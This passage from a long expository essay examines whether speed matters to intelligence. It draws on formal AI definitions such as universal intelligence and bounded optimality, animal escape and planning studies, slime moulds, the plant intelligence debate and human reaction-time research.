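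The argument that limits are superfluous works for some limits but not for delay. A real machine's finite memory restricts which rules *π* it can follow and so lowers its score. But slowness does not affect the score, because nothing in the environment changes during the machine's turn. The definition therefore does not already include delay, the limit that concerned Dennett. The rat example doesn't help either, because it is about brain size. A closer example would be a rat that reasoned as well as a human but took a year to make each decision, and people might well disagree about how intelligent that rat was.

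The other half of the argument is a good objection to any definition that makes an agent less intelligent for using more computing power. It doesn't affect the timing claim, which requires only that the agent respond in time, something an unbelievably powerful computer could easily do.

A better defence is that a definition need not also be a practical test. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. For any fixed list of randomness tests, someone could construct a sequence of digits that follows a pattern and still passes, so mathematicians define randomness as strongly as they can and accept that every test falls short of the definition. Similarly, examiners can't wait a million years for an answer, but that may be a limit on testing intelligence rather than part of what intelligence is.

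We can also add a clock without changing any symbols in the definition. Suppose that every turn lasts one second, and an agent that is still thinking when the second ends sends the action "do nothing". The beer-can machine now does nothing when its twin steps out of the way, so the two machines follow different rules *π* and can have different scores. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the original definition implicitly allows this, but somebody then has to decide how long a turn lasts. It could be a nanosecond or a thousand years, and choosing a few seconds would build the human pace into the measure. Whether the two machines tie therefore depends on the convention chosen for turns, and on whether *π* describes an abstract program or a machine that runs it.

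### A test that starts with a microsecond

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object to definitions of intelligence that leave out physical time. They ask how a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one with the same results, and how anyone could give a test without considering time. They also worry that intelligence would seem easier to build than it is, because an exhaustive search might then be good enough.

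A time limit for each action would be hard to set because it would have to suit agents of very different speeds. If agents could instead act as often as they liked within a fixed period, a very fast agent that did slightly better than chance could collect a huge total reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore use the average reward per action. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and their test includes only environments in which random choices earn zero on average, so an agent gains nothing just by acting quickly.

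But an agent could cheat by acting at random until its average was positive and then stopping. To prevent this, the scoring drops more of an agent's most recent actions the longer it rests. If an agent completes ten actions in the first half of a round and then does nothing, only the first five count.

The test then works as follows.

1. The examiner picks an environment that the agent has not met before, starting with the simplest.
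2. The agent interacts with it until the time limit, which is one microsecond in the first round.
3. The examiner records the average reward, and makes the next environment more complex if the reward was positive or less complex if it was negative.
4. The time limit grows by half, and the next round begins.

The examiner can stop at any time. The agent's score is its average over all the environments used so far.

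The clock here ends each round, as in a timed exam, but within a round the environment does nothing until the agent acts. A slow agent gets fewer turns, or none, but the environment can't harm it while it is thinking.

Time also enters the test through the complexity of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of the number of computing steps it needs for its slowest response. This makes the complexity computable and gives little weight to environments that would keep the agent waiting. They count steps instead of seconds because an environment's complexity shouldn't depend on the speed of the computer that runs it.

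In their illustrations, a human would score zero if the test stopped after a few microseconds and more than zero if it lasted several minutes, while a very fast superintelligence would score above zero in both cases. They conclude that the importance of speed depends on how long the test lasts.

Under the growth rule, an agent that needs 10 seconds for each action first gets to act in round 41, and completes that action about half a minute after the test begins. A copy that is a million times slower first gets to act in round 75, and completes that action after about a year. If the test stopped sooner, the slow copy would score zero. But it starts only about 34 rounds later than the fast one. If the test went on forever and the scores settled down, those rounds would not affect the average, and the two copies would end up with about the same score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the result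 of an endless test as the actual value, so their definition may not separate the slow copy from the fast one, although they designed it to take account of time.

### Bounded optimality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, imposes a stricter time constraint. It begins with the problem that perfect rationality is impossible, because a perfectly rational agent would take the best available action at every instant, and computing which action is best takes time. Much of AI research had therefore aimed at what the paper calls calculative rationality, in which an agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind always chooses the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and the beer-can machine would likewise be too slow in traffic.

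In their mathematics, time passes in steps that don't depend on the agent. The state of the world at step *t* + 1 depends on its state and the agent's action at step *t*. While the agent is still thinking, it takes a null action, which does nothing, and the world still advances to the next step.

Russell and Subramanian also distinguish an agent's program from its agent function, which states what the agent does at each moment given everything it has perceived so far. The same program can produce different agent functions on different machines, because a slower machine outputs more null actions before it acts. This distinction shows where the disagreement about Dennett's two machines lies. The machines run identical programs and have the same *π* when agent and environment take turns, but they have different agent functions when the environment keeps changing while they compute.

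"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" defines an agent as bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in its environment. The definition compares whole programs instead of single decisions because working out how long to think about a decision also takes time, and may be harder than the decision itself. The paper illustrates the idea with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. It also describes programs that meet a weaker version of the standard whatever the deadlines are.

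The economist Herbert Simon had earlier proposed studying systems in which "effectiveness in computation is one of the most important weapons of survival" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian). Bounded optimality also deals with limited computation, but the agent's survival need not be at stake. The score can measure whatever the designer cares about, such as the number of letters sorted.

Bounded optimality also doesn't require the agent to be fast. Suppose a car is about to hit the beer-can machine, and no program the machine could run would move it in time. Then all its programs do equally badly, so all of them are bounded-optimal, including one that does nothing. Over a longer period, though, a program that kept the machine well away from roads would beat one that tried to identify each car. So the slow machine may be running the wrong program for its hardware, even if the same program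 is ideal for its fast twin. This is a criticism of how the slow machine uses its time, and it would no longer apply if the machine had a more suitable program.

Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality as a way to characterise the field of AI, and say the proposal may or may not stand the test of time. It is a standard for judging designs, and someone could accept it and still think that a program badly matched to its machine and environment has some intelligence.

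### Speeding up the agent, the world, or both

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, returned to the question of speed that he and Legg had set aside. He discussed the technological singularity, a hypothetical scenario in which algorithms create ever more intelligent algorithms, and wanted to distinguish an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed alone. If an agent and its world speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same, just as Dennett had said of slowing both down. If only one of them speeds up, the amount the agent can think or observe for each event changes.

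An analyst who receives ten reports in a ten-hour day can spend an hour on each. If she works ten times faster but the reports arrive at the same rate, she has the equivalent of ten hours for each. Her conclusions may improve for a while, but eventually she will have learned all she can from the current report and will be waiting for the next one. If only the reports arrive ten times faster, she has six minutes for each. She is better informed but has less time to reason about each report, so her decisions could get better or worse.

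A difference in relative speed therefore changes the balance between information and thought, not just the quality of a decision. The best balance depends on the task. A mathematician with a well-defined problem needs hardly any new information, while a currency trader needs a lot.

Hutter also considers how people inside a very fast virtual world would see those outside it. The outsiders would look slower "but not dumber". Their replies would take a long time to arrive but would be as sensible as ever.

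Speed alone doesn't supply a missing ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an argument by the AI researcher Toby Walsh that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast the dog thinks. In terms of universal intelligence, speeding up the dog leaves its *π* unchanged. The dog, or a program that stops as soon as it has an answer, would only reach the same answer sooner. But many chess programs find better moves when they have longer to search, so faster hardware gives them better moves by the same deadline.

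### A planner and a reactor

An example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a planner takes 10 seconds to answer and is right 95 per cent of the time, while a reactor takes half a second and is right 70 per cent of the time. Some tasks have a deadline of 60 seconds and others 1 second. Each agent answers once per task and earns one point for a correct answer before the deadline.

| Agent | Average score, 60-second deadline | Average score, 1-second deadline |
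|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.95 | 0 |
| Reactor | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Planner, twenty times faster | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Let *q* be the share of tasks with the long deadline. The planner's average score is 0.95*q*, and the reactor's is 0.70 whatever *q* is. The two scores are equal when *q* = 0.70/0.95, or about 74 per cent. If half the tasks have long deadlines, the reactor leads by 0.70 to 0.475. If 90 per cent do, the planner leads by 0.855 to 0.70. Without deadlines, the planner would lead by 0.95 to 0.70.

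By the same arithmetic, if a machine could run only the reactor's program or the planner's, the reactor's would be bounded-optimal when fewer than about 74 per cent of the tasks had long deadlines, and the planner's would be when more did.

Suppose the planner runs on hardware that is twenty times faster. It now answers in half a second, so it scores 0.95 on every task and beats the reactor on any mix of tasks. Its answers are no better than before, so it again depends on the definition whether the planner has become more intelligent or only more useful.

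Finally, if we add a rival that is always right, answers in a tenth of a second, and takes the prize for each task before anyone else can, the planner and the reactor both score zero on every task. Yet the faster planner is still right 95 per cent of the time after half a second, and the reactor 70 per cent of the time. The new score measures success in a competition, which is only one thing people may mean when they call intelligence relative. It also hides a real difference between the two agents, since the planner would easily beat the reactor if the rival left.

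Deadlines alone don't produce this result. When the only limits were 60 seconds and 1 second, speed affected the scores, but other agents didn't. So a measure can include a clock without depending on an agent's actual neighbours, as long as it uses a fixed list of tasks, like the situations in the hunter example. In universal intelligence, the list is every environment the formula allows, each with a fixed weight.

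### What the formulas leave open

Mathematical proofs can show what follows from each definition, including surprising results such as AIXI getting the top score and the do-nothing program counting as bounded-optimal, but not which definition captures intelligence. Someone who finds AIXI's score absurd is comparing the formula with an idea of intelligence they already had.

Legg and Hutter say that their formula can reasonably be called a definition of intelligence so long as the informal definition behind it is reasonable and they have translated it correctly. They drew that informal definition from ten by psychologists, none of which explicitly requires speed. In the same paper they quote others that do refer to time, including one by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who required appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". A faithful translation of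 Newell and Simon's definition would have needed a clock.

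## Living things that act at different speeds

Newell and Simon did not specify their limits of speed, but an animal's surroundings set definite ones. When a tentacled snake strikes at a small fish, its head arrives in about 25 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), so the fish has less time than that to escape. The quickest responses in nature are reflexes, which are not among the most intelligent responses. This suggests that intelligence is not mostly a matter of responding in time.

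### Six milliseconds to start an escape

Catania (2017), in *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles*, explains how fish respond quickly to a disturbance in the water. A fish has two giant nerve cells called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the brainstem. A pressure wave from the left usually makes the left cell fire. Its fibre crosses the body and makes the muscles on the right contract, while other cells keep the muscles on the left relaxed. The fish bends into a C shape away from the disturbance, then flicks its tail and darts away. Minnows begin to turn as little as 6 ms after detecting the wave and finish the bend within 25 ms, about a tenth of the time a person takes to react to something unexpected.

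A single impulse in one Mauthner cell is enough to set off this escape, according to *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish*, so the fish has no chance to weigh alternatives. Tentacled snakes exploit this. Catania filmed them at 2,000 frames per second and found that just before striking, the snake twitches part of its neck on the far side of the fish. The fish turns away from the twitch, which about 80 per cent of the time takes it towards the snake's jaws, and some fish swim straight into the snake's mouth. A fish that first worked out where the danger was would avoid the trick, but tentacled snakes are rare, and the fish would probably be too slow to escape most other predators.

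The snake's side of the hunt looks more like foresight. When a fish lies at a right angle to its jaws, the snake aims for where the fish's head will be after the turn. Catania tested ten newborn snakes that had never hunted, with a thin transparent sheet between them and the fish, and all ten aimed at the future position. When he used glass, which blocked the pressure wave, the fish didn't turn, but the snakes still struck where the heads would have gone. So the snakes were using an ability that had evolved over many generations, long before the hunt, rather than following the fish or using anything they had learned.

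Some escapes are less automatic. In zebrafish, escapes through the Mauthner cell begin after 5 to 15 ms and escapes through other cells after 15 to 40 ms, according to *Social Experience Regulates Endocannabinoids Modulation of Zebrafish Motor Behaviors*. The later ones are weaker but more variable. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, a 2019 review, stresses that animals often don't flee as soon as they detect a predator, and that many variables affect whether and when they flee. Escaping can therefore involve more deliberation than the fastest nerve pathway, which involves little.

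Reflexes of this kind fit the survival view well, since they act in real time to keep the animal alive. But hardly anyone would choose them as examples of intelligence, except in Cosmides and Tooby's sense of "dedicated intelligence". They show that one can't judge an animal's intelligence by its reaction time, though they don't refute the timing claim, since speed could be necessary for intelligence without being enough.

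Catania's moles are a less extreme example of the same point. The star-nosed mole finds small prey by touch and takes an average of 230 ms to detect an item, eat it and resume searching, which makes it the fastest known forager among mammals. Catania expected it to beat the common eastern mole easily in a race. The common mole couldn't find very small prey at all, but when he used larger pieces of worm, it went almost straight to them by comparing the scent in its two nostrils. Neither mole is obviously cleverer, since they are good at different jobs and only the star-nosed mole's job depends on great speed.

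### When it pays to plan

*A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) points out that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range, so it rarely has time for anything slower than a reflex. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, argue that this changed when vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago. Air is so much clearer than water that these animals could see about a hundred times further. An animal that spots a predator approaching at 5 metres per second has one second to act if the predator is 5 metres away, and 100 seconds if it is 500 metres away. Seeing further therefore increases the warning time *W* in the condition *t* ≤ *W* + *T*.

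But extra time is useful only if there is something to work out. To find out when there is, Mugan and MacIver simulated prey on a computer. The prey tried to cross a 15-by-15 grid to a safe corner or spot on the far side. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast. It chased the prey on 75 per cent of its moves and moved at random on the rest. The researchers compared two kinds of prey.

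- The planning prey imagined possible moves and the predator's likely replies before every step, as a chess player does. It could imagine between 1 and 5,000 future states.
- The habitual prey picked a complete route from a store of routes that had worked before, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did. It picked routes with better past results more often.

In the simulation of open water, the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that could see further were more likely to survive, and planning helped them more. But prey that acted from habit did about as well as the best planners at every range, because nearly all the successful routes were alike and followed the edges of the grid.

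On simulated land, both animals could see the whole grid except where obstacles blocked their view. Mugan and MacIver generated 200 landscapes and measured their clutter by the formula *H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of squares with an obstacle. Planning clearly beat habit only when *H* was between 0.4 and 0.6, that is, when obstacles filled roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the squares. These landscapes had clusters of open and closed ground, like a savanna. The planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way, which prey following a stored route could not do. In emptier or more crowded landscapes, the two kinds of prey did equally well. When Mugan and MacIver cut the range of vision in the most complex landscapes, the planner lost its advantage there too.

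A third kind of prey planned only when moving from an enclosed place into the open or crossing open ground, and otherwise followed habit. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that planned all the time. So even where planning helps prey survive, much of it can be unnecessary.

Planning depth also grows slowly with thinking time. With four possible moves at each step, looking *k* moves ahead means considering 4<sup>*k*</sup> sequences. Six moves give 4,096 sequences, which is about as far as 5,000 imagined states can reach. The shortest route to safety took 14 moves, and there are about 268 million possible sequences of that length. A hundred times more thinking time adds only about three moves to an exhaustive search, since 4<sup>3</sup> is 64 and 4<sup>4</sup> is 256. By the same arithmetic, a fast hunter that thought a million times faster than its victims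 could look about ten moves further ahead. It could gain far more from better methods of choosing which sequences to consider.

The simulation is better evidence for a link between planning and long sight than for one between planning and time. At each step, the predator waited until the prey had imagined its allotted number of states. Short-sighted prey therefore had as much time to think as long-sighted prey, and did worse because they kept losing track of the predator and had to plan from guesses. Mugan and MacIver also gave the prey a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior. They took the habitual prey's routes from the best planner's successes, so the finding that habit does as well as planning means that reusing successful plans works as well as making new ones.

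Real animals fit the pattern only roughly. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but Mugan and MacIver note that there is less evidence of planning in reptiles, and suggest that brain size and warm blood matter too. Among invertebrates, some of the best evidence of planning comes from cephalopods such as octopuses, which live in water but have unusually sharp eyes.

If the result holds, it shows where natural selection would have favoured planning, but it doesn't make survival part of what planning is. The same program would plan a dry walk to a shop just as well if the predator were relabelled as a rain cloud and the safe square as the shop. In open water, the planner and the creature of habit survive equally often, although only the planner works out what to do.

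### A planner that has to keep up with a mouse

Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, tested planning in real time, without a pause. Two laboratory mice crossed a hexagonal arena 2.34 metres wide to reach water, while a robot roamed among the obstacles and blew a puff of air at any mouse it got close to. In 230 runs, the mice avoided the puff 86 per cent of the time. Mice run at about 0.76 metres per second and the cells of the arena are 0.11 metres apart, so a program controlling an artificial mouse at the same speed has about 150 ms to plan each move.

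In a simulation that waited for the program to decide, a standard planning method matched the mice when it evaluated 175,000 branches of the future per move. But the computer could evaluate only about 1,000 in 150 ms, so the standard method would need more than 20 seconds for each move. Espinosa and colleagues then tried a method that branches only where enclosed ground meets open ground, because a choice is likely to matter there. It needed about 100 branches. When both methods controlled an artificial mouse in the real arena, only the second did about as well as the live mice.

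The standard planner is a real counterpart to Dennett's slow machine. It evades the robot as well as a mouse does, but only when the world is paused while it plans. The experiment can't settle whether that makes the planner less intelligent, but it shows how a deadline can make efficient planning matter. Without a deadline, the two methods could produce equally good escapes, and an observer couldn't tell that one had wasted nearly all its computation.

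Programs can succeed at a task nearly as often as mice while behaving differently. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice in the same kind of arena with programs that learned by trial and error in a simulation of it. The mice succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the programs about 80 per cent. The mice waited near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot, kept close to the walls on about 70 per cent of their runs, and visited 77 per cent of the arena. The programs headed for the goal, never kept to the walls, and visited 21 per cent. A mouse avoided the robot after a single puff of air, whereas the programs needed several.

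Han and colleagues say the programs lack an instinct for self-preservation. That lack lowered their performance in this task by only a few percentage points, which suggests that something can evade a pursuer fairly well without caring about its own survival. The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, though. Their training penalized a puff exactly as much as it rewarded reaching the goal, so a slightly riskier shortcut may be a sensible choice. The mice already had a fear of predators, which evolved under the threat of being eaten.

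### Slime moulds that find short paths

Slime moulds are at the slow end of the scale. *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that has no neurons and is often large enough to see, spreads as a network of tubes at between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre an hour, according to *Stepwise slime mould growth as a template for urban design*. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues put it in a maze with food, and it formed a single tube along the shortest path. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* reports that the cell's contractions push fluid back and forth about every two minutes, and that it can rebuild its network within a few hours.

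*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review, describes a harder test from 2010, in which Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues grew the mould on a plate shaped like the Tokyo region, with food in the positions of railway stations. Over about 26 hours, the mould pruned its tubes into a network comparable to the actual railway in total length, efficiency and resistance to broken links. The shortest possible network would have been worse, because one break would cut it in two.

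*PhysarumSpreader* describes the feedback process by which the mould does this. The flow through a tube is roughly *Q* = *D* Δ*P*/*L*, where *L* is the tube's length, *D* is how easily fluid passes through it, and Δ*P* is the difference in pressure between its ends. If two equally wide tubes join the same two pieces of food and one is twice as long, the short tube carries twice the flow. Tubes with more flow widen, so *D* rises in the short tube, which then carries still more. The long tube shrinks and eventually disappears, without any part of the cell comparing the two lengths.

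Whether the mould's behaviour counts as intelligence depends on the definition. The mould solves a problem that people find hard, and it does so in new layouts, so it does well on definitions based on reaching goals. A sceptic could answer that the solution comes from fluid moving through pipes and that nothing in the cell represents a path. That objection doesn't depend on speed, because the mechanism would be the same if the mould finished the Tokyo network in 26 seconds.

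The mould isn't a counterexample to the timing claim either, because its food stays in place for days and 26 hours is soon enough. It would be one only if the useful time *T* were fixed at a human pace. The same is true of other slow organisms. The ancestors of every living species responded in time to whatever mattered most to them, so biologists can't find a lineage that was always too late and ask whether it was intelligent. To study that case, we have to return to machines and thought experiments.

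### The dispute over plant intelligence

The botanist Anthony Trewavas has argued for more than twenty years that plants are intelligent, and that people miss it partly because plants are slow. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Trewavas (2026) defends a definition of intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual", which he borrowed in 2003 from a book on animal behaviour by David Stenhouse. "Adaptive" here means the behaviour makes survival more likely. He says that a zebra running from a lion is intelligent for this reason, and that life itself is intelligent.

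One of his examples comes from the biologist Sonia Sultan, who grew seedlings from inbred lines of a small weed in different conditions. In dry soil the seedlings grew far more root and less shoot, and in shade they grew larger leaves. He also cites Charles Darwin's observation that a climbing plant's tendril will try one hole in a post after another, leaving any that are too small, until it finds one that fits.

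Trewavas's research group found that a touch or a brief wind changes the level of calcium inside a plant's cells within about a tenth of a second. The visible response takes much longer because the plant usually responds by growing, though time-lapse film makes this movement easy to see. In *Plant intelligence dux*, an earlier reply to critics, Trewavas says that animals all move on a similar timescale, which makes their intelligence easy to notice, while plants appear motionless.

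He is probably right about the impression, which repeats the critic's mistake in the luminous room. But correcting that mistake only removes a bad reason for calling plants unintelligent. It doesn't show that they are intelligent. Time-lapse film also makes frost spreading across a window look active. And a Venus flytrap can close in about a tenth of a second, yet few people think it is more intelligent than an oak.

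The main replies to Trewavas don't depend on slowness either. They fall into two groups that are easy to confuse, and the first is about intelligence and related terms. In 2005 and 2006, a group of researchers proposed a field called "plant neurobiology". Amedeo Alpi and many other plant scientists objected in 2007 that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, so the name rested on a loose analogy. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (2026) explains that the proponents chose the label to be provocative and to suggest that organisms without nervous systems might achieve cognition in other ways. It also quotes Lincoln Taiz and colleagues, who reject the idea that the root tip works as a command centre because "regulatory interactions are occurring throughout the plant". This counts against a plant brain, but it doesn't rule out every kind of problem-solving, since the slime mould has no command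 centre either.

Other replies are about consciousness. Taiz and colleagues argued in 2019 that plants neither have nor need consciousness. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt and colleagues complain that supporters of plant consciousness often use the same arguments for consciousness as for intelligence, so they set intelligence aside and examine twelve claims about consciousness alone. One claim is that plants must be conscious because they sense changes and respond to them in useful ways. According to the summary in *Plant emotion revisited* (2026), Mallatt and colleagues answer that all organisms behave in goal-directed ways, and that processes without consciousness can produce such behaviour. If they are right, this argument for plant consciousness fails, but Trewavas's claim about intelligence is unaffected because his definition mentions only behaviour.

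His definition is still open to the objection that bacteria survive very well without much of what people ordinarily call intelligence. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) offers a narrower definition, in which intelligence is flexible and adaptive problem-solving when more than one response is possible, and does not imply consciousness. Darwin's tendril seems closer to meeting this definition than Sultan's seedlings. The tendril tries something, fails and tries again, whereas the seedlings may simply have one pattern of growth for drought and another for shade. Seeing how a plant copes with a problem its ancestors never faced would help to distinguish problem-solving from such set patterns. Some researchers have reported that plants can learn, which would be stronger evidence, but *Plant cognition after Darwin* notes that these reports still need the usual replication.

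### How often animals sample the world

Animals also differ in how finely they divide up time. A light that flashes faster and faster eventually looks steady, and the lowest rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker fusion frequency. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013) collected measurements of it for 34 vertebrate species in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*. The frequencies ranged from 14 flashes per second for the European eel to 120 for the golden-mantled ground squirrel.

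| Animal | Flashes per second | Time per flash | Brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 67 ms | 30 g |
| Brown rat | 39 | 26 ms | 2.3 g |
| Cat | 55 | 18 ms | 28 g |
| Human | 60 | 17 ms | 1,300 g |
| Dog | 80 | 13 ms | 80 g |
| Chicken | 87 | 11 ms | 3.6 g |
| Pigeon | 100 | 10 ms | 2.3 g |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 8 ms | 3.6 g |

Healy and colleagues found that small animals with fast metabolisms in bright surroundings can distinguish the most flashes per second. An extra 10 kilograms of body mass goes with a drop of about 2 flashes per second, and living in dim light with a drop of about 41. They suggest that large animals have little use for very fast vision because it uses energy and their bodies can't turn quickly enough to benefit from it. This fits Dennett's view that speed matters relative to the events an animal has to deal with. It also fits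 the origin claim, as far as vision is concerned.

The differences are small compared with those in the thought experiments. The squirrel's rate is less than nine times the eel's. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a 2022 systematic review that also covers invertebrates, gives a range from 0.57 flashes per second for a snail to between 300 and 500 for a beetle. The researchers who measured the beetle said their figure was not accurate. Even at 500 flashes per second, the beetle's rate would be less than a thousand times the snail's.

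The table doesn't rank species by intelligence. Chickens have a higher rate than people, as do goldfish, at about 67. For 24 of the 34 species, the figure comes from electrodes that record how the retina responds to light, so it describes the eye and not how the animal uses what it sees. The figures also don't show that a second feels longer to a squirrel than to a person, because an electrode on a retina doesn't measure experience.

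Faster vision isn't always better. An eye that gathers light for longer before responding can see better in the dark, and *The speed of sight* (2024) adds that slower sampling may help an animal judge where a slow object is heading. Other animals manage even though they run too fast for their eyes to keep up. Healy and colleagues mention a tiger beetle that has to keep stopping during a chase to find its prey again.

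People have also used cameras to get around the limits of their eyes. A tentacled snake sometimes catches and swallows a fish in 30 ms, too fast for anyone to see what it does. Catania worked it out by filming the strike and watching it in slow motion, which took him far longer than the snake took to eat.

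## Human tests of speed and reasoning

People also differ in how fast they respond, though far less than snakes differ from slime moulds. For more than a century, psychologists have compared people's speed with how well they reason. To do this, they have to measure speed separately from how difficult a problem each person can solve.

Researchers measure speed with tasks so easy that nearly everyone would get them right with enough time, such as pressing a key as soon as a sign appears on a screen. To measure how hard a problem someone can solve, they use problems that many people can't solve however long they have. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of this kind, each problem is a grid of figures that follows hidden rules, and the person has to pick the missing figure. Without a time limit, the score depends mainly on how hard a problem the person can solve. A limit makes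 it depend on speed too, because a slow person may never reach problems she could have solved. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) quotes an old objection that compares a timed test to a high jump in which everyone has to start at the lowest bar and finish within a fixed time, so the best jumpers can't show how high they can go.

### Quick people tend to score higher

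*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants. People with higher intelligence scores tended to have shorter reaction times. The correlation between score and reaction time was about −0.22 when there was only one possible signal and about −0.40 when there were eight.

A correlation of 0 would make reaction time useless for predicting someone's score, and −1 would make the prediction perfect. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with variation in speed, which is 5 per cent for −0.22 and 16 per cent for −0.40. If scores and reaction times both follow a bell curve, the faster of two people picked at random has the higher score about 57 per cent of the time at −0.22 and 63 per cent at −0.40, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So it is common for a slower person to reason better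 than a faster one.

The cause of the correlation is also unclear. Quick thinking might help people reason by letting them combine several pieces of information before they forget any. But Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, mention the important counterargument that training people to process information faster doesn't improve their results on tasks they haven't practised.

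They also report that reaction time predicts death better than high blood pressure or obesity does, and that only smoking predicts it better. This links speed to survival, but it probably doesn't support the survival view. Few people die because they reacted too slowly to a danger, and slow reactions may simply be a sign of poor health.

### What a time limit adds

Many intelligence tests have time limits, so they could favour quick people even if speed had nothing to do with reasoning. Borter and colleagues (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, tried to measure this effect. They gave 200 people a reasoning test in four parts, with three or four minutes for each. In a separate reaction task, the same people saw one, two or four rectangles on a screen and pressed the matching key when a plus sign appeared in one of them. Reaction time and reasoning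 correlated at −0.42. The researchers then estimated the effect of the time limit from the questions people left unanswered near the end of each part, and removed it statistically. The correlation shrank to −0.32, which reduces the shared variation from 18 to 10 per cent.

Borter and colleagues also split reaction time into a part that stayed constant and a part that grew as they added rectangles. The constant part probably reflects alertness and the time taken to see the sign and press the key, while the growing part reflects the time taken to choose between keys. Once they had removed the effect of the time limit, reasoning had almost no correlation with the constant part (−0.07) but a fairly strong one with the growing part (−0.48). The effect of the time limit was related only to the constant part, so a time limit seems to reward a kind of speed that has little to do with reasoning.

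Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze (2002) gave 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tasks. Scores on both kinds correlated with speed on simple clerical tasks, but the correlation was stronger for the timed scores. Wilhelm and Schulze concluded that a timed score reflects both reasoning ability and speed. Borter and colleagues report that an earlier study, in which half the participants took timed tests and half took untimed ones, found no significant difference.

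Time limits can also lower the scores of people who have plenty of time. Gonthier gave 18 problems from an advanced version of Raven's test to 295 students, divided at random into groups with no limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Nearly all the students with no limit finished within 20 minutes. Compared with them, students given 20 minutes worked faster from the start and got fewer problems right, though they finished with about half their time left. The average student in the 20-minute group did worse than about 64 per cent of the students with no limit. Even when students in different groups spent equally long on a problem, those with a limit were less likely to solve it.

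The time limit had much less effect on who scored well. In the earlier research Gonthier reviewed, people kept roughly the same rank with or without a limit. In his own experiment, the gap in accuracy between stronger and weaker students was about the same in all three groups, although the 10-minute test was a less reliable measure. So a timed test can rank people reasonably well even if it underestimates what they can do.

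The students with 20 minutes easily met their deadline and still reasoned worse. This complicates the condition *t* ≤ *T*, which only distinguishes meeting a deadline from missing it. If intelligence depended on real-time pressure, one might expect people to reason at least as well under mild pressure as without it.

### Slower on the hard problems

The usual link between speed and intelligence reverses when problems become difficult. Schirner and colleagues analysed results from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large study of the brain's connections. On simple speed tests, people with higher intelligence scores were faster. The participants also took an untimed matrix test of 24 increasingly difficult questions, which ended early after five wrong answers in a row. On this test, people with more correct answers typically spent longer on each correct answer (a correlation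 of 0.72).

High scorers reach more of the hard questions, which alone could make their typical times longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people's times on each question separately. Higher scorers reached the right answer faster on the first eight questions but took longer on the other sixteen.

Guessing may account for part of this reversal. The comparison includes only correct answers, and someone who can't solve a hard question can get it right with a quick, lucky guess. *The Value of Individual Screen Response Time in Predicting Student Test Performance* (2025) notes that rapid guessing can inflate the link between taking longer and doing well, and that studies of this link have had inconsistent results.

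Eye movements give a better idea of how good reasoners use their time. In *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, von Gugelberg (2026) tracked the eyes of 300 people as they solved matrix problems. Better reasoners spent a larger share of their time on the grid, looked at it for longer before turning to the possible answers, and switched between the grid and the answers less often. This pattern suggests that they worked out the missing figure first and then looked for it. Weaker reasoners switched more often, as people do when they try to rule out the answers one at a time.

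Other recent results only partly agree. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* (2025) found that response times rose more steeply for better reasoners once the problems became hard. It also cites an earlier finding that the best performers spent about three times as long on difficult problems as the worst performers did. But *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* (2025) describes research on ten samples, in nine of which more able people were more likely to solve a matrix problem when they worked on it faster. Both findings could be true, because an able person might spend two minutes on a hard problem that someone else would give up on after 40 seconds, and still fail most often on the problems that take her longest.

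The extra time that able students spend on hard problems may also help them less than it seems to. Gonthier's 10-minute limit largely stopped them from slowing down on these problems, but their accuracy fell no more than other students' did. He suggests that spending very long on a problem brings diminishing returns.

To look for a mechanism, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to that person's scans. Each region had one population of cells that excites other cells and one that inhibits them. The researchers adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until activity across the simulated regions rose and fell together in the same pattern as in the person's brain. Raising excitation relative to inhibition made the regions more synchronised and reduced the average strength of their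 input currents.

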